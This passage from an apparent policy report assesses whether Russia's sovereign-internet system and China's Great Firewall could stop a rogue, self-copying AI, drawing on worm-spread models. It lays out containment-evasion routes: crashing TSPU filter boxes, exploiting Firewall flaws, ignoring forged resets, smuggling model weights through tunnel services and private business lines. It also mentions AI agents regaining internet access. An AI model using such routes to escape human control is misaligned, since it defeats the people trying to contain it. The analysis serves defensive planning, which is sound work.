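Infections grow exponentially at first, then level off as the worm runs out of new machines. Chance differences in the first few infections make some outbreaks much faster than others, so the researchers ran each setting at least 100 times. They counted a defence as completely effective if, in 95 per cent of runs, the worm had infected no more than 1 per cent of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

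The study compared two ways of blocking a worm. Address blocking drops all traffic from machines that defenders have identified as infected, so they have to identify each one. Content filtering drops any traffic that contains the worm's code, wherever it comes from. Even with every network taking part, address blocking worked only if defenders blocked each machine within 20 minutes of its infection. Content filtering worked if it began within two hours of the start of the outbreak, because a single description of the worm's code was enough to block every copy.

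The 20-minute limit follows from the worm's speed. At ten tries a second, an infected machine needs about 20 minutes on average to hit a vulnerable address. If defenders block it sooner, it infects fewer than one other machine on average, and the outbreak dies out. With the same settings, infections double about every 14 minutes, compared with a reported 37 minutes for the real Code Red, so the real outbreak would have left defenders more time. To keep infections to 10 per cent against a faster worm making 100 tries a second, defenders had to start blocking addresses within three minutes or filtering content within 18 minutes. At 1,000 tries a second, even content filtering had to begin within about two minutes.

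Coverage mattered as much as speed. The researchers next modelled the internet's 11,582 autonomous systems as mapped in July 2001, assuming that content filtering began after two hours. When three-quarters of networks filtered traffic at their own edges, the worm still infected more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. When the 40 best-connected providers filtered everything that passed through them, it infected less than 5 per cent. But against a worm ten times faster than Code Red, even the top 100 providers could not keep infections below 18 per cent, however quickly they reacted. Their filters covered 99.7 per cent of the paths between networks, and the worm spread through the rest.

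A government that cuts all foreign traffic has an easier job in some ways, because it does not have to recognise the worm and needs to cover only its own borders. But the cut does little to slow the outbreak abroad, so more and more infected machines will be trying to get through any gaps that remain.

### How much time does a leaky border buy?

A calculation based on the exponential growth in Moore and colleagues' model gives a rough answer, but the resulting rule comes from arithmetic, not observation.

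Suppose that the number of infections abroad doubles every *d* days and that none is yet inside the country. Suppose also that each infected machine makes the same small number of successful crossings per day while the border is open. The running total of crossings then also doubles about every *d* days, and the first arrival comes at roughly the time the total reaches one. Now let a cut stop all but a fraction *f* of the crossings. For one to get through, the outbreak abroad must produce 1/*f* times as many. Growing by that factor takes log₂(1/*f*) doublings, so the cut delays the first arrival by about

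delay = *d* × log₂(1/*f*)

If infections double every day and 1 per cent of crossings still succeed, the outbreak has to make 100 times as many attempts for the same number to get through. That takes about 6.6 doublings, or 6.6 days.

| Infections abroad double every | 10% of crossings remain | 1% remain | 0.1% remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds (Slammer) | 28 seconds | 56 seconds | 85 seconds |
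| 37 minutes (Code Red) | 2 hours | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| 1 day | 3.3 days | 6.6 days | 10 days |
| 1 week | 23 days | 47 days | 70 days |

Tightening the border has diminishing returns. Halving the leakage adds only one doubling time to the delay, whereas halving the outbreak's speed doubles the delay. A government that had already stopped 99 per cent of crossings would have to stop 99.99 per cent to double the delay through border controls alone.

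The rule fails if a copy is already inside, as on MILNET, because the first arrival has already happened. It also overstates the delay if the government acts late. If infections double daily and crossings already average one a day when the cut comes, the same 99 per cent cut delays the first arrival by about 5.4 days instead of 6.6. But the rule can understate the delay once the outbreak abroad has run out of new machines to infect. Attempts to cross then stop increasing, and a 99 per cent cut makes the average wait 100 times longer.

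The hardest number to know is *f*, the share of successful crossings that remain. The share of traffic that remains may be a poor guide to it. Iran cut its international traffic by about 90 per cent in June 2025, but the remaining tenth could have carried most of a worm's attempts or none of them. The rule also treats *f* as fixed, which is reasonable for a worm that tries addresses at random but not for an attacker that looks for gaps. It covers only the first arrival, after which the outbreak inside the country can grow at its own rate.

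### Where an AI differs from a worm

The worms of 1988 to 2003 could use only the methods programmed into them, so a patch or filter that worked against one copy worked against all of them. An AI could look for a new flaw after defenders closed the old one, as OpenAI's agents did when they got back onto the internet in July 2026. It could also rewrite its tools for each attack. Moore and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a worm whose code differed on every machine would make content filtering no better than address blocking. In their Code Red simulation, that would cut the time defenders have to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

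An AI could also choose its targets. In the simulation, only about one in 12,000 random addresses belonged to a vulnerable machine. Even a simple preference can help a worm. CodeRedII, an unrelated worm from August 2001, aimed seven-eighths of its attempts at addresses numerically close to the infected machine's own, where similar software was more likely. An AI could research a country and concentrate on the foreign services the government still allowed through, which would raise *f* over time and shorten the delay. But an AI that needs graphics processors has far fewer machines to choose from than Code Red did, which could slow its growth. Copying took 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests, similar to Code Red's doubling time, but the researchers had supplied the targets.

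The difference that most helps the defender is that an AI model is far larger than a worm. Slammer was 376 bytes long and Code Red about 4 kilobytes. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests takes up about 119 gigabytes, roughly 30 million times the size of Code Red, and would need more than two and a half hours to cross a connection of 100 megabits per second. A government could therefore slow every foreign connection enough that the weights would take days to transfer, while ordinary messages still got through. This would have been useless against Slammer, and would be nearly useless against an AI that found suitable weights already in the country.

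## How far has Russia got in preparing to disconnect?

A government can cut its foreign links within hours only if the equipment is already in place and everyone knows who gives the order. Russia has worked on both since 2019. Its communications regulator, Roskomnadzor, can now filter traffic at nearly every provider from one control centre. In December 2024 it cut people in three regions off from much of the foreign internet. Russia has not shown publicly that it could cut off the whole country while keeping domestic services running.

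### The 2019 law

President Vladimir Putin signed the "sovereign internet" law on 1 May 2019, and most of it took effect on 1 November. According to Richter (2019), in *Sovereign Internet Law adopted*, its stated aim was to let the Russian part of the internet operate independently during an emergency or a foreign threat. This was harder than in Iran, where the state owned the only gateway. Russia had many private providers, and each did its own blocking from a state list of banned sites.

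Under the law, anyone with a line across the border must tell Roskomnadzor what it is for, and operators must report their connections to other networks, according to *Russia's sovereign internet law comes into force*, a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG. Providers may exchange traffic only at exchange points on an official register, and those exchange points must turn away unapproved networks. Providers must also install state filtering equipment, use a national domain name system and take part in exercises.

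Internet Society's *Russia's 'Sovereign Internet' Law* explains that Roskomnadzor can use the equipment to reroute traffic and close lines directly in an emergency. It would not have to wait for each operator to act, which should avoid the uneven, days-long disconnection Iran went through in 2019. Richter notes that the law did not define a security threat, which left the government free to decide what counted as one and how to respond.

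### Filters near the user

The equipment is called TSPU, the Russian initials for "technical means of countering threats". Each box uses deep packet inspection and lets Roskomnadzor block, slow or reroute traffic without the provider's help.

Xue, Mixon-Baca and colleagues (2022), in *TSPU*, found that 70 per cent of the filtering devices they located were no more than two network steps from the end user. Unlike Iran, Russia does much of its filtering at the edges of the network. Roskomnadzor can therefore cut off a single region, but it has to keep a very large number of devices working. Xue and colleagues feared that other countries with similarly scattered networks would copy the design, which went from idea to deployment in only three years.

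In August 2023 the head of Roskomnadzor, Andrey Lipov, said that the boxes covered all mobile, broadband and cross-border connections. Human Rights Watch's *Disrupted, Throttled, and Blocked* (2025) reports that independent researchers had confirmed wide coverage, mainly in home broadband networks. This leaves some doubt about coverage of data centres, which would matter most against a rogue AI because a capable model is more likely to run there than in a home.

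An internet provider that fails to install the equipment or route its traffic through it can be fined up to 5 million rubles (about $62,500), and repeated violations can lead to three years in prison. Small providers with connections slower than 10 gigabits per second may use a larger provider's equipment instead of their own.

The system still runs several versions of its hardware and software side by side, so a site may be blocked on one provider and open on another. A fault can also affect many providers at once. On 14 January 2025, customers of most Russian providers briefly lost access to government websites, Google services and other sites. A specialist on Russian blocking told Human Rights Watch that a TSPU update had caused the failure, and that service returned once providers routed their traffic around the TSPU boxes.

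Russia's internet industry is shrinking to fewer companies, which makes central control easier. Seven companies with ties to the state or to oligarchs manage more than half of the country's internet addresses, and the state-owned operator Rostelecom alone manages a quarter. In January 2024 the government raised the price of a provider's licence from 7,500 rubles to 1 million. But with fewer companies, a mistake by any one of them is more serious. In August 2026 a fault at Rostelecom briefly disrupted major websites and banking apps across the country, according to CNews' *Рунет пережил тотальный сбой. Причиной были неполадки в «Ростелекоме»* (2026).

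### Doing without foreign services

Opening a Russian website may still depend on a computer abroad. To find an address ending in .ru, a resolver first queries a root server for the location of the .ru directory. Independent organisations outside Russia manage the root servers. Russia's national name system keeps its own copies of their data so that Russian sites would remain reachable if the foreign servers stopped responding.

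Providers have had to use the national system since January 2021. Officials said a million people a day were using it by July 2022, still a small part of the population. An outage in January 2024, when many users could not open .ru sites, gave it a partial real-world test. The body that runs the .ru domain blamed an update to a global security extension and said providers on the national system had been unaffected. However, the Internet Society warned that a single national system also creates a single point of failure.

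Encryption certificates have been harder to replace. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, some foreign certificate authorities stopped issuing certificates to Russian sites because of sanctions, so the Russian government set up its own authority. Among widely used browsers, only two Russian ones, Yandex and Atom, accept its certificates automatically. Users of other browsers must install the authority's credentials by hand or switch, and many would probably discover this only after Russia had disconnected.

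The government has also pushed companies to keep their data and websites inside Russia. It learned how much they relied on foreign hosting in 2018, when Roskomnadzor tried to stop the messaging app Telegram by blocking millions of internet addresses. Supermarket scanners, ticket sales and even government websites failed while Telegram kept working, according to *The Slow Death of the Russian Internet* (Peterstam, 2026). In March 2025, Russian and foreign sites failed again when the authorities began blocking addresses belonging to Cloudflare, an American company that speeds up and protects websites.

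Hosting services inside the country carries a different risk in wartime, because an enemy can attack the data centres. In autumn 2026, Ukraine attacked data centres in three Russian regions that belonged to Yandex, the country's largest internet company. Carnegie Endowment's *Ukrainian Drone Attacks Reveal the Cost of Russia’s “Sovereign Internet” Campaign* (2026) reports that almost half of Yandex's infrastructure went down, which caused problems for dozens of large firms. Yandex had only six known data centres, and all three of its supercomputers were in two of the centres that Ukraine hit. It asked other cloud providers to take over its clients' services. Ukraine's government had moved its own servers and critical data abroad after Russia invaded. A country preparing to disconnect would also need backups at home, because it could lose access to those abroad.

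### The drills

The authorities first tried the boxes in the Urals in autumn 2019, installing them in August and September and switching them on for short periods in November. Five providers reported slow connections, poor signals or temporary outages, while at least three had no connectivity problems. At least one provider could not block Telegram. These details come from the providers' reports to the government, which the news outlet RBC described and The Moscow Times' *Glitches Mar Russia's Internet Isolation Test* (2020) summarised. The trial tested filtering and did not attempt to isolate the region.

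In December 2019, officials declared the Russian internet ready for isolation after what a Moscow Times headline called a partial shutdown. Human Rights Watch notes that the authorities have not disclosed the procedures or results of their drills, so there is no public record of what they cut, for how long, or what failed.

The law required a test every year, but the authorities postponed the 2020 test because of the pandemic. The next one ran from 15 June to 15 July 2021 and involved Rostelecom and the four largest mobile operators. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia ‘Successfully Disconnected’ From World Wide Web in Tests* (2021), one of RBC's unnamed sources said that it "tested the capabilities of physically disconnecting" the Russian internet, and another said that the results were provisionally successful. The Kremlin confirmed only that tests had taken place. RBC found no apparent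 disruption for ordinary users, which could mean domestic services coped well or the operators never cut much live traffic. No source said how long any disconnection lasted.

RBC's sources said a test on the night of 4–5 July 2023 examined how the Russian internet would hold up if completely disconnected from international networks. Roskomnadzor called it a success. Rostelecom and the mobile operators MTS, MegaFon and Beeline did not confirm this, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Russia tightens control over the internet*. Nobody published a list of the links that were down that night.

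The December 2024 drill has the best evidence because it visibly affected the public. People in Dagestan, Chechnya and Ingushetia, in the North Caucasus, could not reach foreign websites and apps, including Google, YouTube and Telegram. Most VPNs failed too. Several providers announced that Roskomnadzor's drills were responsible and that the disruption might last a day. Some people also could not order a taxi through Yandex's app. The app may have depended on something abroad, or the filters may have blocked domestic traffic by mistake.

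Sources differ on when internet providers issued notices about disconnection drills. Peterstam links a notice from Ellko, a provider in Dagestan, to a blackout in October 2023, after a mob stormed the airport at Makhachkala. In it, Ellko said it was helping Roskomnadzor develop ways to disconnect the foreign part of the internet. Human Rights Watch dates these notices to December 2024.

Human Rights Watch counted at least seven drills between December 2019 and its 2025 report, so some have left little public trace. No later isolation drill is publicly known, but one may have taken place quietly, since the authorities have repeatedly failed to publish the annual schedule that the law requires. The closest event since then was the removal of YouTube from the national domain name system in February 2026, which Rodeheffer's *Russian Directive Expands Internet Control* describes as a test.

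The claims of nationwide success therefore rest on officials and anonymous industry sources. Evidence from users and providers supports only the narrower claim that Roskomnadzor can block most foreign services in a few regions for up to about a day, with some disruption to domestic ones. Russia has also passed up at least one chance to disconnect from the global internet. In September 2022 a representative of the government's cyber-incident centre, part of the Federal Security Service (FSB), said that the state had seriously considered doing so because of a wave of cyberattacks.

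### The decree in force since March 2026

Roskomnadzor now works under Decree No. 1667, the Russian government's *Об утверждении Правил централизованного управления сетью связи общего пользования* (2025). The decree replaced rules from 2020 and runs from 1 March 2026 to 1 March 2032. It lists 17 types of threat in three groups:

- **Stability:** two threats, covering accidents or overload that cut people off, and loss of service to critical facilities.
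- **Security:** eleven threats, including computer attacks, access to banned information and attempts to get round blocking.
- **Integrity:** four threats, covering failures that stop networks from exchanging traffic, including the loss of links with networks abroad.

The digital ministry, Roskomnadzor and the FSB can all identify threats. Roskomnadzor keeps the official list of threats, and adding one is enough to let Roskomnadzor take central control. It must also approve a response plan for each threat, with the agreement of the ministry and the FSB. Rodeheffer writes that a committee of the three bodies decides when to act, but the decree gives the operational role to Roskomnadzor. If using the TSPU boxes could itself disrupt the internet, Roskomnadzor can choose whether to consult an expert commission.

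Network operators, owners of exchange points and cross-border lines, and hosting companies must each appoint someone to receive instructions, which can come by telephone. They must carry out each instruction by its deadline or report that they cannot. The permitted measures include changing traffic routes and reconfiguring equipment. Disconnecting from the rest of the world is not listed, but an instruction to change routes could have that effect.

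Russian politicians disagree about whether the country might disconnect fully. Aleksei Chepa, a member of parliament, said Russia could do so temporarily if foreigners interfered in the September 2026 elections. Sergei Boyarsky, who chairs parliament's information committee, denied any such plan and said the decree only updated existing rules, according to The Moscow Times' *After Expanding Online Control, Lawmaker Insists Russia Will Stay Connected* (2025). Beeline said nothing would change for its customers. Russia did not fully disconnect during the elections.

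### Would the decree cover a rogue AI?

The decree does not mention AI or self-spreading software, but several of the threats it lists would fit an AI that did visible damage. One is a deliberate or unintentional computer attack on communications networks that could disrupt the internet in Russia, so officials would not have to establish what the AI had been trying to do. Another covers security breaches in critical infrastructure, operators' control systems or the TSPU boxes. A third covers unregistered hosting providers that supply computing power, which might apply to a company renting servers to an AI.

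An AI that quietly copied itself between ordinary company servers would be harder to classify as a threat, because it might not disrupt any network or touch critical infrastructure. This is unlikely to delay the authorities for long, since the government can interpret a threat broadly. The lack of a suitable response plan could delay them more. A plan for a conventional cyberattack might rely on blocking known addresses, but an AI could change the addresses it uses.

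### Mobile shutdowns and whitelists

Since 2025, Russia has practised cutting mobile internet far more than isolating the country. Officials say the shutdowns stop Ukrainian drones from using mobile networks for navigation or targeting. In April 2025, the authorities in Rostov said they and nine other regions had slowed mobile internet at night. People in more than 30 regions reported disruption around the Victory Day celebrations in May.

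FREE Network's *Towards a Russian Internet?* (2026) uses three outside datasets to show that disruption and blocking have increased sharply since the 2022 invasion. One, kept by Access Now, counts a shutdown only when there is good evidence that a government caused it, so it probably misses some.

At first, these shutdowns cut phones off from nearly all online services, including Russian ones. In August 2025 the digital ministry introduced a whitelist of Russian services that would stay available during shutdowns. Peterstam reports that companies on it must keep their infrastructure in Russia and share user information with the state. Human Rights Watch had already found that a program used in Roskomnadzor's TSPU boxes could block everything except approved sites, although people it interviewed said the authorities had not yet used that function.

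The authorities first used a whitelist on a large scale in Moscow in March 2026. *Kremlin Tests Out Its ‘Nuclear Option’ for the Internet in Russia* (Zair-Bek, 2026) reports that couriers could not work and bank terminals stopped functioning, which cost the city's businesses billions of rubles. The government services portal, railway sites and the social network VK kept working, with some trouble. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) reports that the authorities also throttled fibre broadband in cities such as St Petersburg. Mobile networks carry 50 to 70 per cent of Russia's data, so shutting down only those networks leaves a large part of the internet running.

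The shutdowns continued through the autumn. In September, they delayed or blocked drone warnings to some residents, according to Antoniuk (2026), in *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks*. The VPN provider Amnezia recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October. Pedler (2026), in *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown*, reports that they lasted from a few hours to three days and often left wired connections working. Amnezia also noticed a new pattern in which several regions or operators went down at the same moment, and took this as a sign of growing central control. If so, these shutdowns would be useful practice for a national cut.

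The ministry now sometimes announces restrictions beforehand. For two summits in central Moscow on 27–29 October, it said that voice calls, Wi-Fi and whitelisted sites would keep working (Antoniuk, 2026, *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits*). Other outages remain unexplained, including one on 23 November, when people in Moscow and St Petersburg reported trouble with both mobile and home internet (Meduza, 2026, *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet*).

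By November the whitelist had more than 900 services and was close to its technical limit. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that it could not grow indefinitely because of constraints on operators' equipment, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026). The listed services may cover most of what people do on their phones, but they leave out the great majority of businesses, including the small suppliers that large ones depend on.

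### Could Russia cut itself off?

German Klimenko, who chairs a Russian digital-economy fund, said in 2025 that regional blocking through TSPU was very easy. Zair-Bek, a Russian human rights activist, expects the government to extend whitelists to the whole country, whatever the economic damage, if it ever believes its survival is at stake. OSW, a Polish research institute, suggests that Russia might also want to reduce its digital links with the outside world before it escalates against the EU or NATO, to limit the effect of any retaliation.

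Alexander Simonenko, technical director of the Russian cybersecurity company Xilant, considers disconnection "more of a political and media construct than a realistic scenario". He argues that the internet has no single switch and that traffic can find another path when one fails. But he thinks a control centre could reroute and filter traffic throughout the country, and he considers this the more realistic danger. Zair-Bek doubts that Russia could isolate itself without crashing the economy, because it has thousands of operators and dozens of exchange points. Both accept that the state could impose severe restrictions, but doubt that it could cut the country off completely or keep normal life going if it did.

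Gaps in Russia's controls support that doubt, although the government keeps closing them. Until July 2026, a phone with a foreign SIM card could avoid Russian filtering because the foreign operator handled its traffic. Citing Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, Kostenko (2026) reports in *Суверенний інтернет* that Russia had about two million such cards, and that some 500,000 were constantly used to get online. Roaming traffic now goes through the same filters as domestic traffic. Starlink terminals still work in narrow strips along some borders, Zair-Bek writes, and newer VPNs disguise their traffic as ordinary encrypted traffic.

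A whitelist would block most of those VPNs, but approved sites can still let banned content through. In August 2026 the digital ministry began acting against whitelisted sites that carried such content, including advertisements for VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia's Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). Censors can tolerate a few gaps because most people will not look for them, but an AI trying to send instructions to copies inside Russia would need to find only one.

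An AI might also get past the boxes by crashing them. If a box breaks down and stops passing traffic, the decree allows the operator to route around it after notifying Roskomnadzor online. This keeps customers connected when the equipment fails, as it did in January 2025. During a disconnection, however, operators who did this might open the border to the AI, unless Roskomnadzor had also ordered them to shut the underlying lines.

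## What can China's Great Firewall shut out, and how quickly?

China filters traffic at its border every day, so it already has much of the equipment that most countries would lack in an emergency. The filters, known as the Great Firewall, block listed sites and services and let everything else through. Restrictions have gone much further twice, though both times they left gaps that a rogue AI could have used. The Firewall broke encrypted web connections between China and the rest of the world for 74 minutes in August 2025. The government cut the western region of Xinjiang off from nearly everything outside it for ten months in 2009 and 2010.

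### How the Firewall blocks a site

*Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) describes a set of centrally managed inspection devices spread across China's border networks. Someone in China who tries to open a banned site may run into several filters in turn.

One filter inspects DNS queries. When it detects a query for a blocked domain name, it sends back a false address. The forged answer usually arrives before the real one, and the user's computer accepts whichever comes first.

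If the computer already has the right address, the Firewall can still break the connection. When a site doesn't use encryption, a Firewall device scans the request for listed names and keywords. If it finds one, it sends forged reset packets to both computers. A reset is a routine instruction to end a connection, and each computer treats it as coming from the other.

Encryption hides the contents of a page, but the browser normally sends the site's name unencrypted when it opens the connection. A device can check that name against a list and send resets in the same way. The Firewall also blocks some IP addresses.

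Between February 2022 and September 2023, Hoang and Feamster tested 1.02 billion domain names to find out which ones were on the Firewall's blocklists. They found that it blocked 943,000 over unencrypted connections but only 55,000 over encrypted ones. They attribute the difference partly to the extra resources needed to inspect encrypted traffic. Some sites are on one list but not another. For example, a user could reach geti2p.net by entering its numerical address and connecting with encryption. A rogue AI would probably encrypt its traffic too, so the shortest list would apply to it.

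These are all blocklists, unlike the whitelist that Iran used in 2026, so an AI on rented servers abroad would get through until someone added its addresses or site names to them.

### Watching traffic or standing in its path

Many of the Firewall's devices work on a copy of the traffic, so they can add forged packets but can't remove real ones. This is relatively cheap and safe, because the traffic keeps flowing if a device breaks down. It works because ordinary software closes a connection when it receives a reset packet. If an AI controlled the programs at both ends of a connection, it could keep the connection open by having them ignore resets.

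A device in the path of the traffic can discard packets regardless of what the software at either end does. But it has to handle everything that passes through it, and if it breaks down, everyone behind it can lose service. The Firewall has some ability to discard packets. Hoang and Feamster found that after blocking certain requests from inside China, it dropped further packets to the same destination for up to 350 seconds.

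In September 2025, more than 500 gigabytes of files leaked from Geedge Networks, a company that helps develop the Firewall, and from a state research laboratory. DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 2* (2025) reports that Geedge's main product can intercept encrypted connections and relay them, which requires it to sit in the traffic's path. Lantern's *middlebox interference*, a machine-made digest of the leak, lists setups that sit in the path and others that watch a copy of the traffic. It is not publicly known how much of the traffic crossing China's border passes through in-path equipment, so outsiders cannot tell how much the Firewall could stop.

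The Geedge product is only part of the Firewall. Ablove, Walker and colleagues built a working copy from the leaked code and used its quirks to look for the same software in the Firewall (*Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, 2026). Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall* reports that the copy matched one of the three known types of device that forge DNS answers.

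The researchers also found that the code was fragile. Core parts were written in a programming language prone to memory errors, and one database update had made a central component restart. *Wallbleed* describes a flaw in the Firewall's DNS equipment that let outsiders read up to 125 bytes of its memory with a specially written query. According to DomainTools' *Inside the Great Firewall Part 1*, leaked logs show moments when foreign traffic got through because the filters had failed. An AI good at finding software flaws might therefore attack the Firewall itself.

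### Seventy-four minutes in August 2025

The broadest known block of foreign web traffic began at about 00:34 Beijing time on 20 August 2025 and ended by 01:48. Mingshi Wu of GFW Report, a group that monitors the Firewall, measured it as it happened. Wu's *Analysis of the GFW's Unconditional Port 443 Block on August 20, 2025* reports that the Firewall sent forged resets to every connection tested on port 443, the standard port for encrypted websites, regardless of whether the site was on a blocklist.

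Other common ports still worked, including port 80, for unencrypted websites, and port 22, which administrators use to control servers remotely. An intruder abroad controlling a Chinese server through port 22 could have carried on throughout the block. Wu did not have time to test every port. A full scan started at 01:48, after the block had ended.

The block worked differently in each direction. A connection starts with a request from one computer and a reply from the other. When the request came from inside China, the request and the foreign server's reply each triggered three forged resets. When the request came from abroad, only the Chinese server's reply triggered resets, so the request still reached the server, although the connection broke immediately afterward. That would stop an ordinary web session or download, but it would not have stopped the Slammer worm, which spread in single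 packets without opening a connection.

The block disrupted services that rely on servers abroad, including Apple's and Tesla's, according to CircleID's *China Temporarily Cuts Itself Off from the Global Internet*. Nobody has established why it happened. Known Firewall devices send three identical resets, but the resets sent during the block had values that increased from one packet to the next. Wu concluded that they came from either a new device or a known one in an unfamiliar or faulty configuration.

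Some observers suggested to CircleID that China was testing its ability to isolate itself. TechRadar's *China cut itself off from the global internet for an hour* (2025) raised the possibility of a mistake, while noting that most people in China were asleep. The timing does little to settle the question, since engineers also schedule routine maintenance at night. The disruption's restriction to one port also fits both explanations, because a cautious test might start with a single port and a faulty rule might affect only one.

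Whatever the cause, the event suggests that China can disrupt most foreign web use without withdrawing routes or cutting cables, and restore it in little more than an hour. How quickly the block took hold is less clear. The earliest packet record in Wu's analysis dates from 01:31, almost an hour after the start, so it can't show whether the block reached all border networks at once or one after another. Wu's tests from inside China also used only one provider, in Beijing.

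### Ten months in Xinjiang

China's longest regional isolation followed riots that killed nearly 200 people in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in July 2009. The city's Communist Party secretary said the authorities had cut the internet to end the riot quickly and stop violence from spreading, according to *Internet Available in Xinjiang, But Controls Over Information Remain* (Congressional-Executive Commission on China, 2010). The restrictions, which also covered text messages and international calls, soon extended to the whole region and its roughly 7 million internet users.

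The cut began at midnight on 6 July. According to one internet user's detailed account, summarised in Global Voices' *China* (2010), China Telecom's network went first, followed by China Mobile, China Unicom and the education network. The science network stayed up until 9 July, and a basic form of mobile web access lasted until mid-August. The Chinese state controlled all of these networks, yet it took days to close the main ones and weeks to close a minor one.

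Most websites hosted inside Xinjiang kept working. Far West China, a blog by a foreign resident, reported that local government and news sites were available as normal but government sites from Beijing and Shanghai were not. The account in Global Voices says some government sites outside the region were reachable, so the rules may have changed over time. Banks and transport companies kept their internal networks, and the police and other official bodies kept their internet access.

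These exceptions gave some people a way out. Anyone with the right contacts could use a company's network. Others paid for satellite links, travelled to a neighbouring province or connected to its networks from across the border. Some used 56-kilobit modems to dial internet providers elsewhere in China. When the authorities found and blocked a number, people switched to another, and they were still doing so in December.

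How much such a leak would help a rogue AI depends on what the AI needed to send. A dial-up line running at full speed would take about 197 days to carry the 119-gigabyte weights of the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests. That is less time than the cut lasted, but dial-up would hardly be a practical way to spread. The bank and government connections would have been much faster, and an AI could have tried to break into one of the organisations that had them.

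The government began to restore service in December 2009. By 19 January 2010 only four restricted websites had returned, two of them state media, according to the Jamaica Observer's *What Internet?* (2010). Text messages and international calls also began to return that month. Full service resumed on 14 May, about 312 days after the cut began and more than three times as long as Iran's 87-day shutdown. (A user whom Radio Free Asia's *Xinjiang Online, Controls Remain* quoted counted 302 days.)

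The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Trapped in A Virtual Cage* estimates that over 80 per cent of Uyghur websites never came back. This was partly because the authorities kept popular Uyghur sites closed and imprisoned several of the people who ran them. The International Business Times' *China allows Internet access in Xinjiang 10 months after riots* reports that the restrictions also hurt commerce.

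The Xinjiang shutdown shows that China's government will tolerate a long disruption when it thinks public order is at stake. But the rest of the country stayed online, so the region's banks could still reach their head offices and engineers elsewhere could still get software from abroad. A national cutoff would remove that support.

China now has more equipment for isolating a province. Wu reports in *Geedge & MESA Leak* that the 2025 leak showed Geedge had worked for the governments of Xinjiang, Jiangsu and Fujian. Henan province has its own filter for traffic leaving the province, which has at times blocked ten times as many websites as the national Firewall. Provincial filters could also help slow an AI already spreading between provinces, which equipment at the national border could not do.

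### Who could order a national cut?

China's international traffic passes through a small number of gateways run by state-owned operators, the three largest of which are China Telecom, China Unicom and China Mobile. *Mind the IP Gap* (2025) places the inspection devices at or near these gateways. China's network is less centralised than Iran's, which has a single gateway, but more centralised than Russia's, which has thousands of operators. The government would have to instruct only a few organisations, all of which it controls, although the experience in Xinjiang suggests that they might not all finish on the same day.

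The clearest legal power is in Article 60 of the Cybersecurity Law, which was Article 58 until an amendment took effect on 1 January 2026. In the translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the article allows temporary measures such as "restrictions on network communications" in "specified regions". The State Council, China's cabinet, must decide on or approve them. The grounds are national security, public order and major sudden incidents that threaten the security of society.

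The wording suits a regional shutdown like Xinjiang's better than a national one. It is unclear whether "specified regions" could cover the whole country, though this ambiguity would be unlikely to stop a government that believed itself in danger. Getting State Council approval could take longer than Russia's procedure, under which Roskomnadzor can take central control by adding a threat to its own list.

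Officials can act sooner under other articles. Article 52 lets them have prohibited information from abroad blocked at the border. Article 57 requires them to activate an emergency plan as soon as a cybersecurity incident occurs and to make network operators prevent the harm from spreading. Article 55 requires regular drills. If officials had already prepared a plan for self-spreading software, they could start filtering while the State Council considered a wider cut.

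The 2026 version of the law also mentions AI for the first time. Jin Xin, writing on the news site Huanqiu (2026), quotes the new Article 20, which supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for stronger risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. None of the eight articles in the law's chapter on emergencies mentions AI, so a rogue AI would come under the general rules for cybersecurity incidents.

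Those incident-reporting rules, which took effect in November 2025, are broad enough. The Cyberspace Administration of China's explanation of them defines an incident by its harm to networks, systems or data. The cause can be an attack, a software flaw, a malfunction or human action, so intent would not matter, as under Russia's decree. Operators must report the most serious incidents within an hour, according to Cybersecurity Help's *China mandates one-hour reporting for major cybersecurity incidents*. Operators might still have nothing to report if an AI copied itself quietly, and they would have no duty to warn the government about copies spreading abroad.

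### Does the Firewall already keep a foreign AI out?

The Firewall blocks much of the foreign internet, but it mainly controls what people in China can read and use, and it doesn't make the country safe from a rogue AI abroad. Such an AI could get in through servers that are on no blocklist, or in several other ways.

**Commercial tunnels.** Many people in China pay for services known as "airports", which carry their traffic past the Firewall. In *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026) found 3,431 active sites selling these services, probably run by several hundred operators. Of the 1,667 people who answered their survey, 55 per cent used an airport. The researchers recruited respondents through groups interested in avoiding censorship, so the share among all Chinese internet users is certainly lower.

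An airport's customer connects to a server inside China, which passes the traffic to another server abroad. The researchers bought subscriptions to 35 airports and found that 92 per cent of the entry servers were in mainland China. In a week of tests from Beijing in April 2025, the median download speed was 132 megabits per second through an airport and 64 over a direct connection. At the slowest hour of the day, direct connections fell to 7 megabits per second, while airports provided 72. The tests favoured the airports somewhat, because the researchers chose servers with short response times.

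At these median speeds, the larger Qwen model's weights would take about two hours to enter China through an airport, compared with 36 hours over a direct connection at its slowest. A typical monthly plan costs $4.27 for 500 gigabytes, enough to bring in the weights four times. Of the 15 airports the researchers tested in August 2025, 13 could also reach both ChatGPT and Claude.

The government does shut airports down. Only 15 of the 35 subscriptions still worked by late August 2025, a few months after the speed tests. Most entry servers are in China, so the authorities could seize many more if they made it a priority. But the market has survived years of such pressure.

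**Company lines.** Airport operators say they get their speed from private international lines, which telecoms companies lease to businesses. Habib and colleagues could not confirm this from outside, but the speeds they measured fit it. One person in their survey paid several thousand dollars a month for a direct fibre link from mainland China to Hong Kong. Ordinary companies use these lines to connect their Chinese offices with colleagues and computers abroad. An AI that broke into the foreign end of a company's network might be able to reach the Chinese end without passing through the Firewall.

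The resets of August 2025 might not have affected such lines. To close them, the government would have to order the operators to disconnect their business customers, which would stop the legitimate work the lines exist for. Even in Xinjiang, the authorities left companies' internal networks running.

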